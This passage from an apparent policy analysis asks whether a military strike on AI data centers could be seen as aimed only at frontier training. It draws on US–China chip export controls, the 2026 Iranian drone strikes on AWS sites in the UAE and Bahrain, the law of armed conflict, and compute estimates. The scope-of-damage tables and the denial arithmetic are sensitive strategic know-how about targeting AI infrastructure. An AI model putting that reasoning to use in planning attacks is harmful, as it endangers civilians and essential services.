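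The first official responses to the rules themselves were milder. Reuters' *China says U.S. abusing trade measures with chip export controls* (2022) reported that, a day after the rules appeared, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them an abuse of trade measures meant to preserve American "technological hegemony". Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US’ chip export controls* (2022) reported that a commerce ministry official objected to the harm to Chinese companies and American exporters. In *US' new chip export curbs seen as tech hegemony*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, Ma (2022) saw a systematic push to contain China's rise in technology. Mao was still speaking of protectionism and bullying in science and technology a week after the rules appeared, according to Xinhua's *China to work with intl community to oppose protectionism* (2022).

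These officials read the chip rules as an attack on China's technological rise. That reading is far broader than a concern about weapons, but narrower than an attack on the state as a whole. Xi's sentence covers the whole country, but it also covers tariffs, alliances and much else, so quoting it as Beijing's reading of the chip controls would overstate the evidence.

### Countermeasures

Beijing's actions were more restrained than its language. In December 2022, it complained to the World Trade Organization. In May 2023, it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron. That July, it said it would require export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium. In October 2023, three days after BIS tightened the chip rules, China announced a similar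 requirement for graphite, a battery material.

On December 2, 2024, Washington restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need, along with more chipmaking equipment. The next day, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

Most of these measures were the same kind as the American ones, such as license requirements in response to license requirements, and several followed within days. Beijing also had stronger options. In October 2025, after the United States widened its blacklist of companies, Beijing announced rare-earth controls that covered foreign-made products with even small amounts of Chinese material and required case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. Each government suspended its own measure a few weeks later. China already had much of that leverage in 2022 but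 chose to complain to a trade body. A government can accuse its rival of trying to hold back the entire country and still respond to one measure at a time, at least when the measure works slowly and kills nobody.

Beijing also spent heavily on replacing American chips. In May 2024, it set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. It had created the fund in 2014, long before the controls, so the spending partly continued an older industrial policy that the controls made easier to justify.

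### What happened when Washington relented

If Beijing objected mainly to losing the chips, it should have welcomed them back. Washington offered this test twice.

In July 2025, the Trump administration agreed to license H20 exports to China again, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. China's commerce ministry noted the change and asked Washington to drop its zero-sum thinking and lift other restrictions. But on July 31, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden ways to track or disable it, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had made Beijing less receptive by saying on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

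The H200 was a more generous offer, because its processing score is more than three times the 2022 limit. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved customers. China's foreign ministry replied mildly about mutual benefit, and BIS began considering applications individually in January 2026. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that BIS had approved that many Nvidia and AMD chips by the end of May, though the records marked them as not yet shipped. In July, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quoted a senior Commerce Department official telling Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

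This time, much of the delay came from Beijing. It let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

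An H200 matches the peak processing performance of an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong are equivalent to roughly 600,000 H100s. That is about 11 percent of the 5.6 million estimated earlier for all of China, and more than seven times the computing capacity of the Horinger campus. Beijing was willing to go without this much compute, at least for a while, even though its own companies wanted it. It would not accept the same loss from a foreign attack, so the amount of compute lost is not enough to predict how it would react.

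The opening narrowed again in November 2026. On November 17, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason. Two days later, a new American rule extended the controls to chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a loophole in the existing limits.

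According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for chips they know will go to a data center that provides companies headquartered in China with computing power scored at more than 12 million points. An H200 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, or one two-thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is far too few for frontier training, so the rule also covers much smaller users. It applies to any company headquartered in China, whether or not the company has military ties. The rule also added license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but repealed most of a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration drew up in January 2025.

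The easing therefore produced politer statements but no sign that Beijing had revised its view of American aims. It was also a poor test of that view, because Washington was offering older chips, charging for access and keeping the power to halt sales again. A Chinese planner whose trust in the Americans had not changed since 2022 could have refused the chips simply because relying on them looked unwise.

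### Why Beijing read the controls broadly

One explanation for the Chinese reaction is that the controls were broad. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, a summary by a US government laboratory, described them as aimed at China's chip, advanced computing and supercomputer industries. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called the policy "a genuine landmark" in relations between the two countries. If so, a strike confined to one training program would give Beijing less reason to see a campaign against its industry. But Xie was already talking about containment in 2021, before the controls, so their breadth can at most have confirmed what he believed.

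American officials did more damage by stating the motive themselves. Chinese analysts did not have to infer from a list of thresholds that Washington wanted the largest possible lead, because Sullivan had said so and BIS had repeated it. An attacker with a narrow aim would need every senior official to describe that aim the same way for years beforehand. That would be hard for any government, especially one that does want to stay ahead.

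Beijing also had reasons to exaggerate. When Xi spoke of encirclement, he was addressing business people after a period of weak growth, and a hostile foreign power was a convenient explanation for it. The same threat justified spending on domestic chips. The mild countermeasures fit this account, since a government that truly expected the limits to cripple its economy might have restricted mineral exports sooner. After a strike, public accusations would therefore be weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believed. Those leaders might settle privately while denouncing the attacker at home, though the denunciations could also make settling harder. But exaggeration does not easily explain the 600,000 chips left in Hong Kong. Leaving them there held back Chinese companies, and governments rarely accept that much harm to support a public claim. Fear of dependence is a better explanation, perhaps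 combined with a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers from competition.

Beijing's existing distrust is the explanation that best fits the timing. Beijing described American policy as containment before the 2022 rules, kept doing so as the rules changed, and treated the later concessions warily. This explanation is the least encouraging one for an attacker, because a government that is already deeply suspicious, like the one in the worked example, would prepare for a wider attack even after seeing restraint.

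Still, that distrust had causes, including the measures against Huawei, and Chinese specialists disagreed about Biden when he took office. Better American conduct over several years might have changed some of their minds, but the chip controls tended to increase distrust. If an American president said that a strike was aimed only at frontier training, Chinese leaders would remember that Washington had also called its chip controls narrow and then extended them from training chips to an inference chip and to rented computers abroad.

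## Comparing with the 2026 drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf

Unlike export controls, the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 put working data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain out of service. The strikes are the closest real case so far to an attack on AI computing, though Iran had a different aim. None of the reasons it gave concerned training AI models, and the services that failed were mostly everyday ones such as banking and food delivery.

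### What the drones damaged

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, part of the UAE operations of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lost power. The technology news site The Stack reported that AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck its infrastructure. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an independent log of such notices, reproduces the fuller account that AWS later posted on its status page. AWS said there that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a drone strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had also damaged that facility. The strikes had damaged the structures and cut the power, and water used to fight the fires had caused more damage.

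Other accounts differ, mainly about Bahrain. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, treats all three sites as deliberate targets. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from a British defense think tank, says that debris from a nearby strike hit the Bahrain site. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or was meant for something else. Amazon could inspect the buildings, so its statements are the best evidence of what the drones damaged, but they are not evidence of where Iran was aiming.

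The timing of the strikes is also in dispute. RUSI puts all three on the morning of March 1, the first two before sunrise. But according to Pingoru's *Alkira incident* (2026), AWS recorded the first failure in the UAE at 4:51 a.m. US Pacific time, which was 4:51 p.m. in the UAE, so RUSI may have confused the time zones. The errors in Bahrain began 17 hours later, just before 9 a.m. local time on March 2. Three strikes around dawn on the same day would suggest a single operation, but with a 17-hour gap, the damage in Bahrain could have come from a second decision or from an attack on something else.

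Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. AWS advised customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe, according to the news site 404 Media.

AWS's recovery estimates for Bahrain kept getting longer. At midday on March 2, it expected recovery to take "many hours", and by late afternoon it expected at least a day. At the end of April, it said that restoring its operations in Bahrain and the UAE would take several months, and it stopped billing customers there, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

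In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE availability zones, the one that had failed first (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS divides each of its regions into these zones, which are groups of data centers separate enough for one to fail without the others. AWS also said that most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or copies. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that data held only in Bahrain was lost as well, because the damage there covered several zones. In early March, AWS had counted one damaged facility in Bahrain, so later attacks probably did much of the harm.

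A government choosing its response on March 2 would have relied on a forecast that the outage would last about a day. An attacker that intends only a brief outage also cannot be sure how long the damage will last, because fire and water can turn a power outage into permanent data loss.

### Iran's reasons kept changing

Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. By Amazon's account, however, this was the one site that no drone hit directly. The claim may be true, or the Revolutionary Guards may have taken credit for an accident. Either way, after claiming the damage, Iran could no longer persuade Bahrain that it was unintended.

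Tasnim, another Iranian news agency, then published a longer list of what the Guards considered legitimate targets, including offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. On March 31, the Guards named 18 companies. According to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*, the Guards accused American technology and AI firms of designing and tracking assassinations in Iran, and threatened to strike a listed company's facility for each further assassination. They told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometer to evacuate.

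That list was hard to reconcile with Iran's first explanation, that it was concerned with military computing. The list included Palantir, whose software helps armed forces choose targets, but also the bank JPMorgan, the carmaker Tesla and G42, an Emirati AI company.

The threat included a condition, which could have helped its audience see a limited aim. "One facility for each assassination" is a simple rule, and from it Israel and the United States could tell what would make the strikes stop. But the next day, a strike damaged Amazon's operations. Amazon was not among the 18 names, although it had been on Tasnim's earlier list. The condition had also changed by July.

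| Date in 2026 | Iran's stated reason | What Amazon or Bahrain said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 and 2 | To learn how data centers supported enemy forces | Drones hit two UAE sites, and a strike nearby damaged one in Bahrain |
| April 1 | Retaliation for assassinations | Fire at an unnamed company after "Iranian aggression" |
| July 22 | Retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin | No confirmation from Amazon |
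| July 24 | The site supplied information to the American military | No comment from either |

Iran's claims about the later attacks are unreliable. In April, the Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's data center in Bahrain, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that manages AWS systems there. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports a July claim that missiles had destroyed the center's main infrastructure, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported another claim of destruction two days later. Unless these were different buildings, at least some of the claims were false.

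RUSI's analysts, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia, identified three plausible reasons for the strikes beyond the stated ones. The strikes did economic damage by scaring investors away from the Gulf and hurting companies that drive the American stock market. They might also have weakened enemy forces, or shown how far those forces relied on the sites. And they disrupted daily life, which made the war real to people in the UAE. Jarnecki and Sylvia think Iran may have wanted all three at once. Two of the three have little to do with military computing, so within weeks well-informed observers had settled on something close to a broad reading. They based it on the choice of target and the effects of the strikes, since they had no access to Iranian decisions.

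### How the targets responded

Far more people commented on the attacks than took any action that can be traced to them. Bahrain's interior ministry presented the strike as an attack on Bahrain. It said in April that its crews were putting out a fire at "a facility of a company as a result of Iranian aggression", according to Gujarat Samachar's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026). The ministry did not name Amazon. Iranian state television presented the strike as a blow to the United States that happened to land in Bahrain. Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026) describes the same buildings as American infrastructure.

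The UAE's known response is defensive. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the country is considering putting data centers underground. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which was to take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, still had not signed a lease in September. If the strikes caused that delay, they harmed the country's future in AI more than its present computing. But OpenAI did not comment, and large leases are delayed for many reasons.

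Amazon urged customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia, and committed to replacing the equipment. It declined to comment on Iran's claim about military use, and in its notices it blamed "the ongoing conflict" without naming Iran. Amazon hosts both banks and armed forces, so it has good commercial reasons to be cautious, and its silence is not evidence either way about what the data centers were running.

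Washington's reaction is the hardest to isolate, because American forces were already bombing Iran. Just Security, RUSI and UNIDIR all analyze the strikes without quoting any American official who called them an attack on the United States. CSIS recommends that Washington announce such a policy, which also suggests that it had none when the drones struck. Even so, this apparent restraint is weak evidence of how Washington would react to a strike on American soil. The United States was best able to retaliate, but its public lost no services, and the people who could not reach their bank accounts lived in countries that did not own the sites. If an attacker hit a campus in Memphis or Inner Mongolia, one country would lose both the property and the services.

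Some analysts thought the strikes marked a turning point. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called them "a harbinger of what's to come", and Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, raised the idea of missile defenses for data centers. UNIDIR worries that a war could spread, because cloud work moves across borders and an attacker might feel compelled to hit servers in a neutral country. A legal analysis in Just Security gives some support to that worry, concluding that Iran started armed conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain by attacking data centers and other targets there that were not American military facilities.

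A sceptic would answer that the data centers were a tiny part of what Iran attacked. Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states on February 28 alone. Even if it had launched only 300 in the whole war, the three damaged data centers would equal 1 percent of that number. Iran also struck oil facilities, and RUSI considers the closure of the Strait of Hormuz to be Iran's main way of imposing economic costs.

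The sceptic is right that the strikes could teach the Gulf governments little about what Iran wanted, because officials had already watched missiles hit oil tanks and military bases. This limits the value of the case, since a peacetime strike on AI computing would be the main evidence of the attacker's aims. But the count of missiles understates Iran's interest in Amazon. The Guards publicly claimed to have hit the company again in April and twice in July, so they at least thought the target worth publicizing.

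### What Iran could have known

Iran had reason to think that AWS served its enemies. AWS is one of four companies in the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud program, and several news organizations reported that American forces were using Anthropic's Claude model, which runs on AWS, for intelligence and target identification during the war. But this does not show that the buildings that burned hosted any military work. UNIDIR and Just Security both find no public evidence that they did, and The Intercept could not establish what the sites had been doing.

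Contractors must normally keep US government data inside the United States, unless it is on Defense Department premises or an official authorizes an exception. Just Security therefore doubts that classified files were in the Gulf. But data takes time to travel, so armed forces that need quick answers from an AI model have a reason to run it close to the fighting. If American forces used the data centers at all, Just Security thinks they more likely ran AI models there than stored files.

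RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the data centers. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say which building serves whom. They also move work around, so even an attacker with a well-placed spy inside the company could have information that was out of date within hours. On March 2, AWS had shifted traffic for most services out of the damaged Bahrain zone within about three hours of the first errors. Customers who had kept everything in that zone were stuck, but they were as likely to be banks as armies.

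A major power would have better intelligence than Iran, but it would still have to convince others of what it knew. If it had intercepted proof that a data hall ran the rival's targeting software, publishing that proof would expose the source. If it kept the proof secret, people in the target country would know only that a cloud company's building had been hit and that some apps had failed.

### The legal test for a data center

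Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, defines what armed forces may attack. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, but Just Security treats the definition as customary law that binds them anyway. An object is a military objective if it meets two conditions:

1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
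2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it, in the circumstances ruling at the time, offers a definite military advantage.

Anything that is not a military objective is a civilian object, which no one may target. For a data center, "use" means what it does now and "purpose" means what it will do later. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is not enough to make a data center a military objective, because the particular building has to serve the armed forces. A building that stores military intelligence or runs military AI would easily meet the first condition, but one that keeps personnel files for park rangers would not.

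The second condition excludes hypothetical advantages. Backups elsewhere reduce the advantage of destroying a military system but do not eliminate it. UNIDIR likewise holds that an attacker should assess this condition without considering backups.

On the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether a building is a military target must presume that it is civilian. Some doubt is tolerable, depending on the target's value and the harm a mistake would do, but the attacker must make that judgment before it fires. Iran therefore cannot justify the strikes by its stated purpose of finding out what the centers did. According to Just Security, Iran more likely struck because enemy forces might have been using the sites, in which case the lawfulness of the attack depends on how much doubt Iran had. The reason Iran gave in April, retaliation for an assassination, is not relevant to either condition.

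An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The rule of **proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of **precautions** requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm. For example, the attacker might use a cyber operation against the military customer's servers instead of a bomb.

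Governments and lawyers disagree about how these rules apply inside a shared building. Suppose one hall holds a defense ministry's image analysis and a bank's customer records. The United States and Israel hold that a building that can't be attacked in parts becomes a military objective as a whole, so the attacker need not count the loss of the bank's servers. Under the view most prominently associated with the International Committee of the Red Cross, the attacker must weigh that loss and look for a way to spare the servers. The American position suits a country that is usually the attacker, but it would also give the widest freedom to anyone who bombed a shared data center in the United States.

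The defending side must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks, which could mean keeping military work out of data centers that serve hospitals and banks. South Korea, for example, has a separate data center for its defense ministry. But Israel argues that the large cloud companies offer it computing power that government data centers can't match.

### Losses the law leaves out

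The legal test of proportionality concerns death, injury and physical damage. Just Security notes general agreement that mere inconvenience does not count, so an attacker could lawfully ignore the trouble people in Dubai had reaching their bank accounts, unless it led to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether disabling a system without physically damaging it counts as harm, or whether data is an object that an attack can destroy.

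An attacker could therefore follow every legal rule and still leave most of a country feeling attacked. If the UAE sites had been running American targeting software, Iran might have had a lawful case for striking them. The failed payments would have counted for almost nothing legally, yet they were what most people in the UAE noticed. Ministers answer to the public, so a legal opinion from the attacker's lawyers is unlikely to change how they read the attack.

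A strike on frontier training would be harder to defend under Article 52(2) than a strike on a site that runs military AI. Just Security says that having trained a military application in the past is not enough to make a data center a target. An unfinished model has no military users yet, so the attacker would have to show that its future military use was much more than speculation. If the two countries were at peace, the attacker would first have to justify using force at all under the UN Charter.

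The attacker's legal case would also undermine its political message. The attacker would have to argue that the new model was almost certain to serve the rival's armed forces to show that the campus was a lawful target, but it would want to say as little as possible about weakening those forces if it hoped to persuade the rival that its aim was limited.

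## Testing whether a strike could be confined to frontier training

Officials would most easily believe that a strike had a limited aim if it stopped the training of one new model and left everything else running. Whether a strike could do that depends on how AI companies use their chips and how quickly a company that loses some chips can resume training on others.

### The same chips do both jobs

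A chip used to train a model one day can run a finished model for customers the next. The reverse is harder, because a data center built to serve customers may lack the fast links that large training runs need. The servers at Huawei's Horinger campus suit both jobs. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, cite Huawei documents describing servers for training large models and running them, and think the campus probably has a varied set of users.

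Training now also includes a great deal of inference. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the model's numbers to make the better attempts more likely. Producing those attempts is inference, the same process as answering a customer's question. It also needs less communication between chips than pretraining, so a company can spread it over several sites. An attacker that spared every hall where chips seemed to be running a model rather than training one might leave much of the training untouched.

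AI research also uses inference. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies increasingly have AI agents write code and run experiments for the next model. In one week of July 2026, this work took about 12 percent of the company's research and development (R&D) compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These agents are finished models in use, so an attacker that mainly feared AI improving itself would have a reason to hit inference too, which would broaden its aim beyond training. Hitting inference would also interrupt safety research, which Anthropic estimated used 6 percent of AI research compute that month, and would weaken any claim that the attacker was acting for safety.

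### How laboratories divide their compute

AI companies rarely publish how they use their chips, but Epoch AI has compiled figures for three of them, which the table uses. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from filings they made when they went public on the stock market. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain.

| Company and period | Compute for R&D | Compute for inference | R&D share of the two |
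|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 was split roughly evenly between serving customers and other uses.

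Most of an AI company's R&D compute goes to running experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that it never releases, rather than to final training runs for released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computing than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

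If R&D takes half of a company's compute, and a tenth of that goes to final runs, final runs take about 5 percent of the company's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Their final runs would have used at most 2 or 3 percent of the world total. This figure is rough because it applies one company's 2024 ratio to five companies in 2025. The other chips were ranking videos and advertisements, running smaller companies' models, generating images or testing research ideas. Any damage beyond the final runs would almost certainly hit one of these uses.

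### Four scopes of damage

An attacker might damage a region's power supply, a whole campus, a building used mainly for training, or a single training run. The table's entries are judgments based partly on what happened in Iraq, Serbia and the Gulf.

| What is damaged | What else stops | What the target can see | How long the damage lasts | How soon training could resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional power supply | Homes, hospitals, factories, water pumps | A blackout, with the loss of training hidden inside it | A day to more than a year | Hours to weeks, if it stopped at all |
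| Whole campus | Every tenant's research and services | Dark or burning buildings and a list of failed services | Months | Weeks, by displacing other work |
| Building used mainly for training | Experiments and any services in the same hall | One damaged hall among working ones | Months | Days to weeks, by displacing other work |
| Single training run | Little or nothing | A failed or flawed model, perhaps with no obvious cause | Days to months | Almost at once, on the same chips |

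Cutting a region's electricity is the least selective option and might not stop training. Some of the largest planned campuses will have their own power stations, so training there could continue through a blackout that shut down nearby hospitals and water pumps. Ministers would then see essential services fail while the training that the attacker said it wanted to stop continued.

A whole campus is a clearer target, particularly if it serves one AI company. Amazon's campus in Indiana, which mainly serves Anthropic, held the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), or roughly 40 percent of the compute Anthropic was using. That makes it one of the best candidates for a site devoted to frontier AI. But if its work was divided in the proportions that Anthropic's total spending suggests, about 190,000 H100-equivalents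 were serving customers. Those customers reportedly include the American armed forces, though their work may run elsewhere.

A strike is most likely to do damage that is both visible and selective if it hits a building used mainly for training. The operator would know what had been running there and could tell the government. On the imagined ten-hall campus, officials would see two halls destroyed and eight still serving the bank and the defense ministry. The strike would be selective only if the damage stayed inside the two halls and they had been used mostly for training that month. In the Gulf, the water used to fight the fires spread the damage.

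Damage to a single training run is the narrowest kind, because the chips survive. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so if a good copy exists, the company loses only the work done since that copy was saved. If engineers discover late that the model is flawed, they may have to repeat most of the run. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer that started later with better chips and methods could catch up. One ruined run could therefore waste at most roughly nine months of computing time, and the usual loss would be much smaller. The government might never learn that anyone had attacked the run.

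### How long it takes to train again

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some used far fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

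Suppose a company has 100,000 chips of the H100 class, each completing 4×10^14 useful operations per second:

1. Together they complete 100,000 × 4×10^14 = 4×10^19 operations per second.
2. A run of 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ 4×10^19 = 2.5 million seconds.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes about 29 days.

The example's speed is somewhat optimistic. It assumes that the chips achieve 40 percent of an H100's peak, which is 9.89×10^14 operations per second at the usual precision. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent in pretraining and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China.

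| Share of peak speed achieved | Days for 100,000 chips to complete 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 40% | 29 |
| 35% | 33 |
| 15% | 78 |
| 5% | 234 |

A real run mixes the two stages, so a month is closer to the best case, and two or three months would be unsurprising. A company that lost an entire run of this size could still repeat it within about three months if it had another 100,000 suitable chips.

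By the estimates used earlier for each campus's share of national capacity, 100,000 H100s are about 0.4 percent of the American stock of 28 million and 1.8 percent of China's 5.6 million. China's stock may be smaller. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites a newer Epoch AI estimate that gives China about 10 percent of the world's AI compute instead of 15, which would make 100,000 H100s 2.7 percent of its stock. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for 17 groups of 100,000.

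### What lasting denial would require

To keep the target from ever assembling 100,000 chips, an attacker would have to destroy 99.6 percent of American AI compute, or 98 percent of China's. Even that might not be enough, because the target could train more slowly. At the per-chip speed in the example, about 10,600 chips, less than 0.05 percent of the American stock, would finish 10^26 operations in nine months.

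The target would also keep buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so companies bought roughly 13 million that year. 何 puts the American share of compute acquired since 2022 at 72 percent. At that share of 2025 purchases, the United States would acquire another 100,000 H100-equivalents about every four days, and China, at 10 percent, would need about four weeks. Both countries would now need less time, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). New chips still need a building with power and cooling, and other buyers have already ordered most of them. But a government that considered the lost model urgent could move its developer to the front of the queue.

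The more selective a strike is, therefore, the less lasting its effect is likely to be. Destroying one training hall might spare the computing that the bank and the ministry use, but the company could train again within months. Preventing that would mean destroying so much of the country's compute that the bank and the ministry would lose theirs as well. Officials who saw damage on that scale would have good reason to read the strike as an attack on national power, even if the attacker cared only about stopping the next model.

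These numbers change considerably for bigger models. Kaplan's figure covered most Claude models, not all, and another forum user, replying to backslashN, suggested that the largest had used more. A run of 10^27 operations would occupy a million H100s for 29 days, or 106,000 for nine months. A million H100s are 3.6 percent of the American stock but 18 percent of China's. Horinger has the equivalent of only about 81,000, so a Chinese company would need several large sites working together, or chips abroad, to finish such a run in a few weeks. A strike on one or two of those sites could stop the run for much longer than a strike on one or two American sites could stop an American run.

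An attacker might therefore disable China's largest training runs with damage that is modest in absolute terms, but Chinese officials would still see their country lose a large share of its best computing capacity.

### Why a limited strike could still hurt

Repeating a training run takes much less compute than developing a new model. A country reduced to 100,000 chips could repeat a training method its engineers already knew, but would have little compute left for the experiments needed to develop the next one. At OpenAI in 2024, such experiments and other research cost more than nine times as much as the final training runs. An attacker that wanted to slow progress in general, rather than block a particular model, could therefore partly succeed without destroying almost every chip.

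A simple model gives an idea of how much. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to:

(research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If a company keeps its researchers but loses half of its R&D compute, its research pace falls to 0.5^0.45, or about 73 percent, of what it was. Losing 10 percent of the compute slows research by only about 5 percent. To halve the pace, an attacker would have to destroy 79 percent. The 0.45 exponent is an assumption, and research might slow more than this for some time after a sudden loss. But if the exponent is roughly right, even slowing research substantially would require damage far beyond one hall.

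Suppose a company divides its compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, and an attacker somehow destroys every research chip and no others. The company then moves half of its remaining chips to research. By the same equation, its research continues at 73 percent of the old pace, while its customers lose half of their service. Banks and hospitals would face a shortage even though the attacker hit only research chips, because the company, perhaps on government orders, put research first. Ministers would probably blame the attacker for that shortage too.

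Moving work is also harder than comparing totals suggests. Chips scattered among dozens of halls can't do the same pretraining as 100,000 chips on one fast network, even if there are just as many of them. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and engineers would need time to adapt a half-finished run from one type to another. Epoch AI points out that developers may also be unable to reassign to research the compute that cloud partners use to offer the developers' models on their own services. This was roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total in 2025. Large, well-connected clusters are scarce enough that losing one could matter more than its share of national capacity implies.

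A strike that ruins the final run late in a project destroys perhaps a tenth of what the project cost, because the company has already paid for most of its experiments and its engineers remember what worked. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learned what works could reproduce a frontier model for a fraction of the original cost, and the original developer is even better placed to do so. A strike months earlier might cost the target more, but the attacker would have less evidence that the project was dangerous.

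The attacker may want only a short delay. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A one-month delay to the leader would close a sixth of a gap that size. It might also allow time for an urgent negotiation or for the attacker to finish its own model. A strike on one hall could be both selective and effective for purposes like these. The target would still have to believe that no second strike would follow.

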